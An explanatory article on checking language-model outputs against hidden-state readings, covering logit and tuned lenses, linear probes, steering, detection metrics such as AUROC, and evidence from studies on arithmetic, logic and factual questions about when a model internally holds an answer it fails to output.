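# Checking a language model's output against its internal representations to detect and correct errors

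## How a model's internal state is read and compared with its output

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs a computation through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers that anyone with full access to the model can record. Sometimes the model outputs a wrong token even though these vectors contain enough information to work out the right one. Some methods try to exploit this by decoding an answer from the vectors, comparing it with the output, and flagging or correcting the output when the two differ. These methods don't change the model's weights.

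*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its set-up with the sum 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The tens column adds to 14, and the carry of 1 from the units column makes 15, so the tens digit is 5. If the model loses the carry, it outputs 4 instead. A small classifier, given only the vector the model held just before it output that digit, might still return 5. A program that compares the two digits could then catch the mistake.

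Errors like this hypothetical one do occur on longer sums. On 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the open model Qwen3-4B (about four billion parameters) got the first six digits right and then wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The columns further right add up to 899,060, which is close to the million needed to produce a carry but short of it. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to name the correct digit, and it did so for 31.73% of the digits Qwen3-4B had got wrong. That result covers only one task and one small model.

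### Tokens, layers and the readout

Models differ in how they split text into tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Qwen3 gives every decimal digit its own token, which is convenient for arithmetic because a wrong digit is exactly one wrong token.

Each token becomes a vector, and each layer adds something to that vector:

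$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one token position at depth $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes, including information from earlier positions. Each layer adds to the vector, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, this vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers.

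After the last layer $L$ comes the readout, a matrix product followed by a softmax:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The function norm rescales the vector. The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), so multiplying it by the rescaled vector gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding the model emits the most probable token; otherwise it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to a single token, so the vector can contain much information that the token does not.

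### Lenses and probes

The cheapest way to decode a hidden state is to pretend the model has already finished. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the readout and applied it to the layers in between:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$, plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and decodes $h_\ell$ directly, which requires no training. When GPT-2 reads a sentence that begins "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens shows intermediate layers ranking "oreceptor" first, before later layers settle on "oregressive". So the internal reading (the value that a lens or classifier decodes) can be wrong while the output is right, and a disagreement between the two does not by itself show which one to trust.

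*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the assumption behind the lens, which is that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This is not guaranteed. As nostalgebraist observes, a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. The assumption is still plausible, because a layer that only adds to a vector can easily leave the coordinates unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones.

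The logit lens fails on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that on BLOOM and OPT 125M its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that, averaged over many texts, the lens systematically gives certain words more probability than the model's final output does. On GPT-Neo-2.7B this gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest models they compared from another family, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A check built on such a lens would report many disagreements, most of them caused by the lens itself.

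Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a small learned correction in front of the readout:

$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's final distribution and $q_\ell^{\text{tuned}}$. The method now assumes only that a linear map and a shift can convert the hidden state to the format the readout expects. Training needs no labelled answers, since the target is the model's own output.

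A drawback of the tuned lens for error-checking is that where the model is wrong, the lens learns to predict the wrong token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a related criticism from Gurnee and colleagues, that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, translates a hidden state according to how small changes in it would affect the output. The logit lens is the special case in which the translation leaves the hidden state unchanged. The Jacobian lens is recent, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) already give it a section in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

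The tuned lens may also not be the better instrument in practice. Belrose and colleagues found it closer to the final output than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but they had trained it to match that output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) instead measured how often the sought answer appears among a lens's top ten tokens, and found the tuned lens slightly worse on most of the six models it tested.

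A probe drops the readout altogether. It is a small classifier or regressor that learns, from examples with known answers, to map a hidden state to whatever quantity the researcher wants. For digits, a logistic probe keeps one weight vector $w_i$ per digit and returns the best match:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \in \{0,\dots,9\}} w_i^\top h_\ell$$

Probes carry assumptions about format too, and the choice matters a good deal. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried several on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers, with the first digit of the result as the target. A linear regression, $\hat{y} = w^\top h_\ell + b$ rounded to the nearest integer, stayed poor at every layer. The logistic probe and a small neural network reached about 92% for the digit the model was going to emit. So did a circular probe, which projects the hidden state onto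 a plane and reads the digit off the angle, like a clock hand:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h_\ell,\; w_2^\top h_\ell), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

Someone who had tried only the linear regression might have concluded that the digit was not in the model's internal state. The opposite mistake, concluding too much from a successful probe, is a bigger subject that needs separate treatment.

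### Decode, compare, decide, act

The methods follow the same four steps whichever of these tools they use. They decode an internal reading from a hidden state, compare it with the emitted token, check whether the mismatch is large enough to matter, and act on the result.

The comparison can be a simple equality test. Sun and colleagues train one probe to predict the digit the model will emit and another to predict the correct digit, and flag an error whenever the two predictions differ. Wen and colleagues use a looser test. In the 123 + 392 + 136 example, they would decode the column sum (14, of which they keep the 4) and the carry from the right, then check whether the emitted digit is consistent with both. The comparison can also be learned. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a random forest to estimate whether the answer is right from features such as the rank of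 the emitted token under the lens at each layer.

Deciding whether a mismatch counts as an error is a separate step because internal readings are noisy. Rounding down would turn a decoded carry of 0.97 into 0, but it would be rash to reject an output digit for fitting a carry of 1. Most methods therefore include a threshold or tolerance that someone has to choose.

The possible actions ask for different amounts of information:

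- *Flag* the output, which passes it on with a warning or a score.
- *Abstain*, which withholds the answer.
- *Re-prompt*, which adds text to the context and lets the model try again. Wen and colleagues' version of this begins "That step looks incorrect."
- *Override*, which replaces the emitted token with one derived from the internal reading.
- *Steer*, which adds a vector to the hidden state, $h' = h + \lambda v$, and leaves the choice of token to the readout. In Wen and colleagues' version $v$ is the probe's weight vector for the digit it predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

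A method that flags an answer, abstains or re-prompts the model only needs to detect that something is wrong. Overriding the answer requires knowing the right one, and so does steering, since the steering vector has to point toward a particular answer. This difference hardly matters for a YES-or-NO question, because a wrong YES implies NO, but a wrong digit leaves nine other candidates.

### Measuring detection and correction

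Because detecting an error and correcting it are different achievements, they need different measures. A detector gives each output a score $s$, higher for outputs more likely to be wrong. The standard summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC (many papers write AUC). Draw one wrong and one right output at random; then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

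An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every wrong output scores above every right one. AUROC depends only on this ranking, not on the choice of threshold, so it can differ greatly from accuracy. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO, without a probe, gave an AUROC of 0.89.

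Some papers instead report a detector's plain accuracy, which should be read against the base rate of correct answers. On trivia questions to Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues' classifier on logit-lens features judged correctness with 78.2% accuracy, but calling every answer correct would have scored 69.9%. On Llama 2 13B, the classifier's accuracy was almost the same, at 77.9%, but this was a much larger improvement because calling every answer correct would have scored only 59.1%.

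For methods that change the output, two rates do most of the work:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\#(\text{wrong before, right after})}{\#(\text{wrong before})}$$

$$\text{preservation rate} = \frac{\#(\text{right before, right after})}{\#(\text{right before})}$$

Wen and colleagues call the correction rate "true positive correction" and the preservation rate "false positive preservation". Neither rate means much alone, because a method that never changes anything preserves 100% and corrects nothing. When they replaced the model's digit with a probe's wherever the two differed, the correction rate was the 31.73% from the opening example and the preservation rate was 97.65%. The loss of 2.35% of right digits matters more than it seems to, because Qwen3-4B's right digits outnumbered its wrong ones about six to one.

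### What "without retraining" leaves in

These methods leave the language model's weights frozen, but the tuned lens and probes still need training. The tuned lens needs a modest run of 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 65 million tokens of ordinary text. Probes need labelled answers. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on 8,000 addition problems, which a computer can label automatically. For open trivia questions, Liu and colleagues needed a second model, GPT-4o, to judge which answers were correct before they could train their classifier. The classifier doesn't need these labels at inference time.

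The check used by Wen and colleagues still depends indirectly on outside supervision, because its two probes learned from true column sums and true carries. The researchers describe it as relying on the model's internal coherence, and contrast it with a probe that predicts the correct digit, which relies on outside supervision directly.

The methods also need the model's hidden states, so they cannot be used on models available only through a service that returns text. The exception is a signal that also appears in the output scores. Villuri and colleagues use the gap between YES and NO, which requires only the log-probabilities of those two tokens.

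### Not the same as voting

Self-consistency voting, a better-known way to catch errors without retraining, samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. It compares outputs with each other, so it works on any model that returns text, but it requires running the model many times. A consistency check in the sense used here compares one output with the internal state that produced it, and usually adds only a few small matrix products to a single run.

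The two also catch different mistakes. Voting helps when the model can reach an answer by several routes and errs on only some of them. It adds almost nothing when choosing a single token after a fixed text, because with enough samples the most common token is the one with the highest probability, which greedy decoding would have produced anyway. Villuri and colleagues' small model ranked YES above NO on all 1,200 conclusions, so a vote restricted to those two answers would, with enough samples, return YES every time.

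## What it takes to show that the right answer is inside the model

Suppose a model, asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, answers 79 instead of 80, and a probe on its hidden state returns 80. Saying that the model had the answer but failed to give it would conflate three claims. The answer is *decodable* if a lens or probe can recover it from the hidden state. The model *uses* it if changing that part of the hidden state changes what later layers compute. The model *expresses* it if it appears in the output.

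A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on later layers or the output. The information can also raise the right token's score, but not enough for the model to choose it. Overriding a token only requires the answer to be decodable, because a program outside the model makes the replacement. Steering also requires the readout or a later layer to respond to the direction of the vector added to the hidden state.

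To get from "a probe finds the answer" to "the model has the answer", one has to accept four premises:

1. The probe returns the right answer on new questions, including those the model gets wrong.
2. The hidden state supplies the answer, and the probe does not work it out for itself.
3. The probe reads the answer, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. The rest of the model draws on the same information.

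### Probing the errors alone

A probe can be accurate over all questions and still fail on the ones that matter here, which are those the model answers incorrectly. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that predicts the model's output will also be right 90% of the time, but it will be wrong on every question the model gets wrong.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, therefore scored their probe on the model's errors. Their prompts state the right answer. A typical one sets KEY1 to "apple", adds 256 filler tokens, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds 256 more, and asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word a dozen times, which makes errors likely. The answer is always one of about 50 words, so guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, answered 20% of the prompts correctly. In 64% of its errors it output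 another word from the list, and on those trials a linear probe on the final hidden state returned the right word 73.9% of the time. Karim and colleagues call such failures procedural hallucinations, because the model fails to follow an instruction rather than lacking a fact.

The readout turned the final hidden state, a vector, into a wrong word. A linear probe works much like the readout, with one row of weights per candidate, so for most of these errors, different weights in the last step would have produced the right word.

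The 73.9% is the best result from four settings. With 512 filler tokens, the probe recovered 39.0%. On a harder task, where one key receives three values in turn and the model has to give the first, it recovered 35.4% at 256 tokens and 12.4% at 512. All of these results beat guessing, but in the three weaker settings the probe failed on most errors. The results also come from a single small model on artificial prompts.

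### When the probe does the work

The main objection to probing is that the probe may compute the answer itself from inputs stored in the hidden state. If the hidden state $h$ preserves enough detail to reconstruct the prompt $x$, then anyone who can compute the function $g$ that gives the right answer $y = g(x)$ can get $y$ from $h$, even if the model never computed it. For example, someone who can add can get 80 from a vector that stores only 74 and 6.

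How serious this problem is depends on the task. Karim and colleagues' probe had nothing to calculate. The same kind of probe scored only 1.9% on the embedding at the final position, before any layer had run, so the layers must have carried the word there. Factual questions are also fairly safe if the probe is trained and tested on different facts, because a small set of weights fitted to other questions can't store who wrote a particular book. Arithmetic and logic are harder because the same rule applies to every item. A probe that has learned to add will add new numbers too, so testing it on unseen sums doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the addition.

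One reply is to limit the probe's capacity. Suppose the hidden state stores two digits $a$ and $b$ separately, so that a linear probe's score for digit $k$ splits into two parts, $u_k(a) + v_k(b)$. To return the last digit of $a+b$ every time, the probe needs

$$u_k(a) + v_k(b) > u_{k+1}(a) + v_{k+1}(b), \qquad k = (a+b) \bmod 10$$

for all 100 pairs of digits, where $k+1$ wraps round from 9 to 0. Now add up the 100 inequalities. For a fixed $a$, $k$ takes each value from 0 to 9 once as $b$ varies, and so does $k+1$. The same holds for a fixed $b$, so both sides contain exactly the same terms and their totals are equal, which is a contradiction. A linear probe that always returns the last digit must therefore be reading a hidden state in which the model has already combined $a$ and $b$.

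Even a linear probe can compute the right answer itself. For addends $a$ and $b$, a probe can give each candidate answer $k$ the score $2k(a+b) - k^2$. This score is linear in $a$ and $b$ and highest at $k = a+b$, so the probe can return the full sum from the two addends alone. If $k$ is restricted to single digits, the same score still gives the correct last digit for the 55 pairs of single-digit addends that need no carry.

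A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. It keeps the inputs and the type of probe but replaces the real labels with random ones, which the model is unlikely to represent. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) takes this idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019). It gives each cause-effect pair a fixed random bit and trains the probe to predict that bit. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. This detects a probe that memorises, but not one that has learned a real rule, because random labels follow no rule. For arithmetic, a better comparison is a probe that receives only the operands.

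The problem gets worse as the decoder gets more powerful. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave sums like the one about tungsten and carbon to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with 671 billion and one trillion parameters. They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. They then applied the logit lens to the hidden states at the filler positions and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpret the 50 top-scoring tokens.

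The logit lens has no trained weights, so it can't learn to add, but the interpreter is a language model with its own knowledge. On sums that DeepSeek V3 got right, the interpreter's top two guesses were the two addends 82.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the true addends in the list with random integers, the interpreter still named both true addends 39.2% of the time, presumably because the list also included element names, from which a language model can recall atomic numbers, such as 74 for "tungsten".

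### Changing the question to flip the answer

A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the answer, such as the topic or the wording. To rule this out, researchers build counterfactual pairs, which are two prompts that are as alike as possible but have different right answers. A probe that relies on what the prompts share will return the same answer for both.

Ding and Zhang include such pairs in a three-part test. They count a hidden state as encoding the answer if a frozen linear probe recovers it, the same probe gives the opposite answer on the counterfactual version, and control directions score at chance. They applied the test to 80 yes-or-no questions about stories that contradict common sense, taken from the causal reasoning benchmark CLadder. In one story, smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probe only on stories that agree with common sense, so a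 probe that had learned to follow world knowledge would have failed on the test questions. They created the counterfactual version by swapping cause and effect in the question.

| Measure | Accuracy across nine models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.969–1.000 |
| The model's own Yes or No | 0.350–0.525 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 0.500–0.583 |
| Control task with random labels | 0.639–0.692 |
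| Random directions | 0.548–0.659 |

The probe easily passes the first part of the test. The logit lens recovered almost nothing from the same models, so a check based on it would have missed whatever the probe detected.

For the second part, Ding and Zhang give no separate flip rate. But the probe accuracies are all multiples of 1/160 (after rounding), which suggests that they cover both versions of the 80 questions. If so, the probe failed to flip on at most five pairs for any model.

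The controls scored above chance. Thirteen of the 31 pairings of cause and effect appear in both the training and the test questions. If all pairings were equally common, a probe that memorised those 13 and guessed on the rest would score about 0.71, so memorisation could account for the results on random labels. The real probe still scored at least 0.30 above the control task on every model.

A bigger problem is that swapping cause and effect changes the form of the question along with the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and wrote six new families of items to separate the two. In some, *a* causes *b*, while in others *a* and *b* share a common cause or are only correlated. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B was right on every item, but so was the model, which answered Yes to all 48 questions where *a* caused *b* and No to the other 96. There was therefore no gap between the internal reading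 and the output on these cleaner items. Probes fitted to one phrasing of the original questions also transferred poorly to other phrasings, averaging 0.67. For these reasons, the gap between 0.97 and 0.50 is weaker evidence of an unstated answer than it looks.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

With factual questions, a probe may be reading the model's uncertainty, since uncertain answers are often wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to judge whether answers from models of seven and eight billion parameters were correct. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, a probe reading the hidden state at the last generated token had an AUROC of 0.71. This rose to 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The best score based on output probabilities was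 0.75. But probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on rarely beat the output probabilities, so most of what carried over was information that the output already contained.

Comparing several answers to the same question is a harder test for a probe, because question difficulty can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to select one. In some of the categories where the model showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

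Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn the comparison into a definition of knowledge. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$ (different phrasings count separately), $B$ the plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any score computed from the model. Then

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

is the share of right–wrong pairs that $S$ ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities. They tested three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

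The study tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. On average, $K$ was 40% higher for a linear probe trained on other questions than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

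One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma mostly answered BMW, which has an engine called the B58. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, but a probe that had only learned to give higher scores to answers sharing a word with the question would have done the same. Even "Volvo Buses" got a probability of only 0.465 of being correct. The averages are better evidence than this example, since word overlap is unlikely to help with questions about spouses or authors.

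The probe read hidden states that the model computed after receiving the question together with a candidate answer, so the averages show that the model can recognise the right answer when someone supplies it, but not that the answer was decodable while the model was choosing its own. Gekhman and colleagues found that using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% with the right answer added to the samples by hand.

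### Tests of use

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the effect. Ding and Zhang took the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and removed the direction along which the two prompts in a pair differ most. The divergence between the model's output distributions for the two prompts fell by 96%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. However, they did this after the last layer, where only the readout remains, so making the two vectors more alike was almost certain to make the outputs more alike. Another method, designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to tell the labels apart, reduced the divergence by only 22%, so the direction they removed probably carries a lot of information besides the answer.

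In another experiment, they replaced the model's final hidden state on 42 questions it had got wrong with one from a question it had got right, which corrected 24 of the answers. But at that point in the network, replacing the whole vector amounts to copying the other question's answer, so the result doesn't show what the original hidden state contained. Changing only the component along their chosen direction shifted accuracy by at most 0.025.

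Brauer and colleagues ran a more convincing test. They took pairs of sums that differed in one addend and copied the model's key-value cache (the stored vectors that later positions attend to) from one run to the other, at the filler positions only. With 50 dots, this raised the other sum's answer 70 places, from rank 88 to rank 18 among the possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens often decodes the changed addend raised it 65 places, while copying the other 41 raised it 12. So the positions where the addend is decodable are also the ones that most influence the answer. Their influence is partial. In a similar experiment on sums with a single looked-up fact and 100 dots, the model switched to the other sum's answer in 13% of cases.

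### Measuring what the output leaves out

Karim and colleagues describe the gap between hidden state and output in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $y$ is the right word, $h$ the final hidden state and $\hat{y}$ the model's highest-scoring candidate, they define

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(y; h), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(y; \hat{y}), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

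Because $\hat{y}$ depends only on $h$, it can't contain more information about $y$ than $h$ does, so $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. A low $\eta$ means that the output leaves out most of the hidden state's information about $y$. Despite its name, $I_{\text{used}}$ measures the information in the output, not the information the model's layers use to compute it.

It is hard to estimate mutual information with a vector of thousands of numbers, so Karim and colleagues work from error rates. For $M$ equally likely candidates and an error rate $\varepsilon$, Fano's inequality gives

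$$I_{\text{used}} \ge \ln M - H_b(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

where $H_b(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. In the setting with the 73.9% probe, the model ranked the right word first among the 50 candidates in 25.5% of trials. The bound is then 0.45 nats (a unit of about 1.44 bits), out of a possible 3.91. The probe's accuracy, put into the same formula, gives 2.32.

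These two figures do not give an estimate of $\eta$. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information in the output, but showing that the output carries little information would require an upper bound. For example, a model that said "banana" whenever the right answer was "apple", and "apple" whenever it was "banana", would always be wrong on those words, yet its output would reveal the right answer. The figure of 2.32 also comes from error trials alone, and Karim and colleagues treat it only as a rough proxy.

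Whether an answer counts as unexpressed also depends on which part of the output one examines. Two of Ding and Zhang's nine models answered Yes to all 80 questions, but a model that always answers Yes can still produce informative scores, as happened in Villuri and colleagues' logic test. Comparing a probe only with the emitted token can therefore exaggerate how much the model leaves unexpressed. Gekhman and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires the probe to beat the scores as well.

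### Operands without a sum

When a model makes an error, its internal representations sometimes don't contain the right answer. In the sums that DeepSeek V3 got right, Brauer and colleagues could decode the first addend early in the filler, the second later, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. In the sums it got wrong, they could still decode both addends but not the total. The model had apparently retrieved the two facts and failed to add them. Such cases are not rare, since DeepSeek V3 got only 24% of these sums right even with 50 dots of filler. Kimi K2 showed a similar pattern.

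The logit lens could not decode the total, but the model may still have represented it. A trained probe can find information that the lens misses, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment. However, a linear probe would not settle the question here, because it can compute the total from the two addends itself. If the model never computed the total, a check that looks for the model's own total would have nothing to recover. A program could still decode 74 and 6 and add them, but it would have to know that the task was addition, and it would be doing the step the model missed.

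## Why the output and the internal reading disagree

A check can't recover the right answer if the model never worked it out, as seems to have happened in DeepSeek V3's failed sums. But when a probe returns the right answer and the model outputs a wrong one, there are several possible explanations. The readout may be so biased toward one answer that the evidence has no effect, or it may not respond to the direction in which the hidden state stores the information. A late layer may overwrite a right answer with a wrong one. Different parts of the model may promote different tokens, and those promoting wrong tokens may outweigh those promoting the right one. Finally, the probe itself may be wrong. Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others.

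### A yes-or-no answer depends on one number

Suppose a model may answer only YES or NO. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so under greedy decoding the model emits YES whenever $z_{\text{YES}}$ is greater than $z_{\text{NO}}$. Each score is the product of one row of the readout matrix and the rescaled final hidden state $\tilde h = \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$, so the difference between them is

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}})^\top \tilde h = u^\top \tilde h$$

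Villuri and colleagues call $m$ the margin. The answer is YES if $m$ is positive and NO if it is negative, so nothing else in the hidden state affects the answer.

To see how this can go wrong, split $\tilde h$ into its average $\mu$ over many questions, a part that depends on the right answer ($y = 1$ for YES and $-1$ for NO), and a remainder $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\tilde h = \mu + y\,d + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = u^\top\mu + y\,u^\top d + u^\top\varepsilon$$

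The first term is a fixed offset, the second is the signal and the third is noise. If the offset is much larger than the other two, $m$ never changes sign and the model gives the same answer to every question. The offset does not affect the AUROC of the margin, because adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking.

This explains the logic test in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions and to 503 more that were all invalid. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 on the original 1,200 and 0.968 on all 1,703. The model's margin for YES over NO also ranked the conclusions fairly well, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it was positive every time.

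Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing one number, the threshold $\tau$ that the margin $m$ must exceed for the answer to be YES. They fitted $\tau$ on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and measured accuracy on the one left out. Averaged over all 30, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting $\tau$ to the median margin worked just as well and requires no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

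No threshold on the margin would give much more than 81% accuracy. The margin's averages for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of $\Phi(1.72/2) \approx 0.805$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe's direction separated the groups by 2.28 standard deviations, so the readout missed some information, but the offset accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

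The offset also varies with the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one phrasing therefore works less well on another. Accuracy was 77–83% where the offsets were similar and 63–75% where they differed by two standard deviations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved Qwen3-0.6B's offset almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The examples left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing the bias toward YES.

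These results come from synthetic English problems and models of up to eight billion parameters. Part of the signal also has little to do with logic. A probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible.

A model can also fail to answer either YES or NO. When Qwen3-8B could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word, and its accuracy was 84.8%. Restricting it to those two answers raised its accuracy to 94.3%.

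### When the readout misses the information

If $u^\top d$ is close to zero but $d$ is not, moving the threshold doesn't help. The hidden state still differs between questions with different right answers, but along a direction that barely affects the readout. A probe then has a high AUROC while the margin's AUROC is near 0.5, and only a method with access to the hidden state can recover the answer. If $d$ is also close to zero, both the linear probe and the margin have AUROCs near 0.5.

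Villuri and colleagues found something close to the second case when Qwen3-0.6B had to verify an ant's final position after four to six moves on a grid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the readout missed a good part of the limited information the model had computed.

In Qwen3-4B, which was right on 93.2% of the logic problems, the probe's advantage almost disappeared. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 problems the model got wrong (63.4%), but its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was wrong on about 30 problems the model got right.

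The signal can have the wrong sign. When the prompt asked for the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. It ranked almost every pair of conclusions backwards, so changing the threshold would not correct it.

On Ding and Zhang's causal questions, the probe was right about 97% of the time, while the logit lens did little better than guessing. The output may be missing information that the model represents internally, or the model may be strongly biased toward Yes, which would produce similar figures for the lens and the output because both are accuracies with the threshold at zero. Ding and Zhang argue against a bias because always answering Yes would score 47.5%, and most of their models scored something else. But one of them, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, scored exactly 47.5%. Ding and Zhang published the Yes and No probabilities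 for each question, so anyone could settle this by computing the margin's AUROC.

The information may also be in the wrong place. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether models can identify who is to leave in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Choosing the nearer name gives the right answer for "told" but not for "promised". A version of Qwen3-0.6B answered 25.0% of the "promised"-type questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the best linear probe scored 90.3%. Qwen3-14B did better but chose the right paraphrase only 58.3% of the time, while the probe scored 100%.

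Those probes read the hidden states at the two names and the verb, but the model has to answer from the end of the prompt. The information may never have reached that position, in which case a better readout would not have helped. The benchmark is also small, with 48 items in three languages, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the best result over all layers and combinations of positions makes the probe look better than it is.

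### How the readout develops in training

A readout can miss information because it is itself learned. Between two points in training, the score of token $v$ changes by

$$z'_v - z_v = (h' - h)^\top w_v + h'^\top (w'_v - w_v)$$

where $h$ is the rescaled final hidden state, $w_v$ is the token's row in the readout, and primes mark the values at the later point. The first term comes from the change in the hidden state and the second from the change in the readout. A model may therefore start to give right answers because its hidden states have improved, because its readout has, or both.

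He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined the hidden states and the readout separately in Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints. The readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Near the start of that period, a probe on Pythia-6.9B identified almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model chose between singular and plural verbs at chance. They then decoded the same hidden states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best of these was at chance. A constant preference for one verb form could also produce chance accuracy, as with Ding and Zhang's results.

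To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between probe and output, though the final losses were almost the same.

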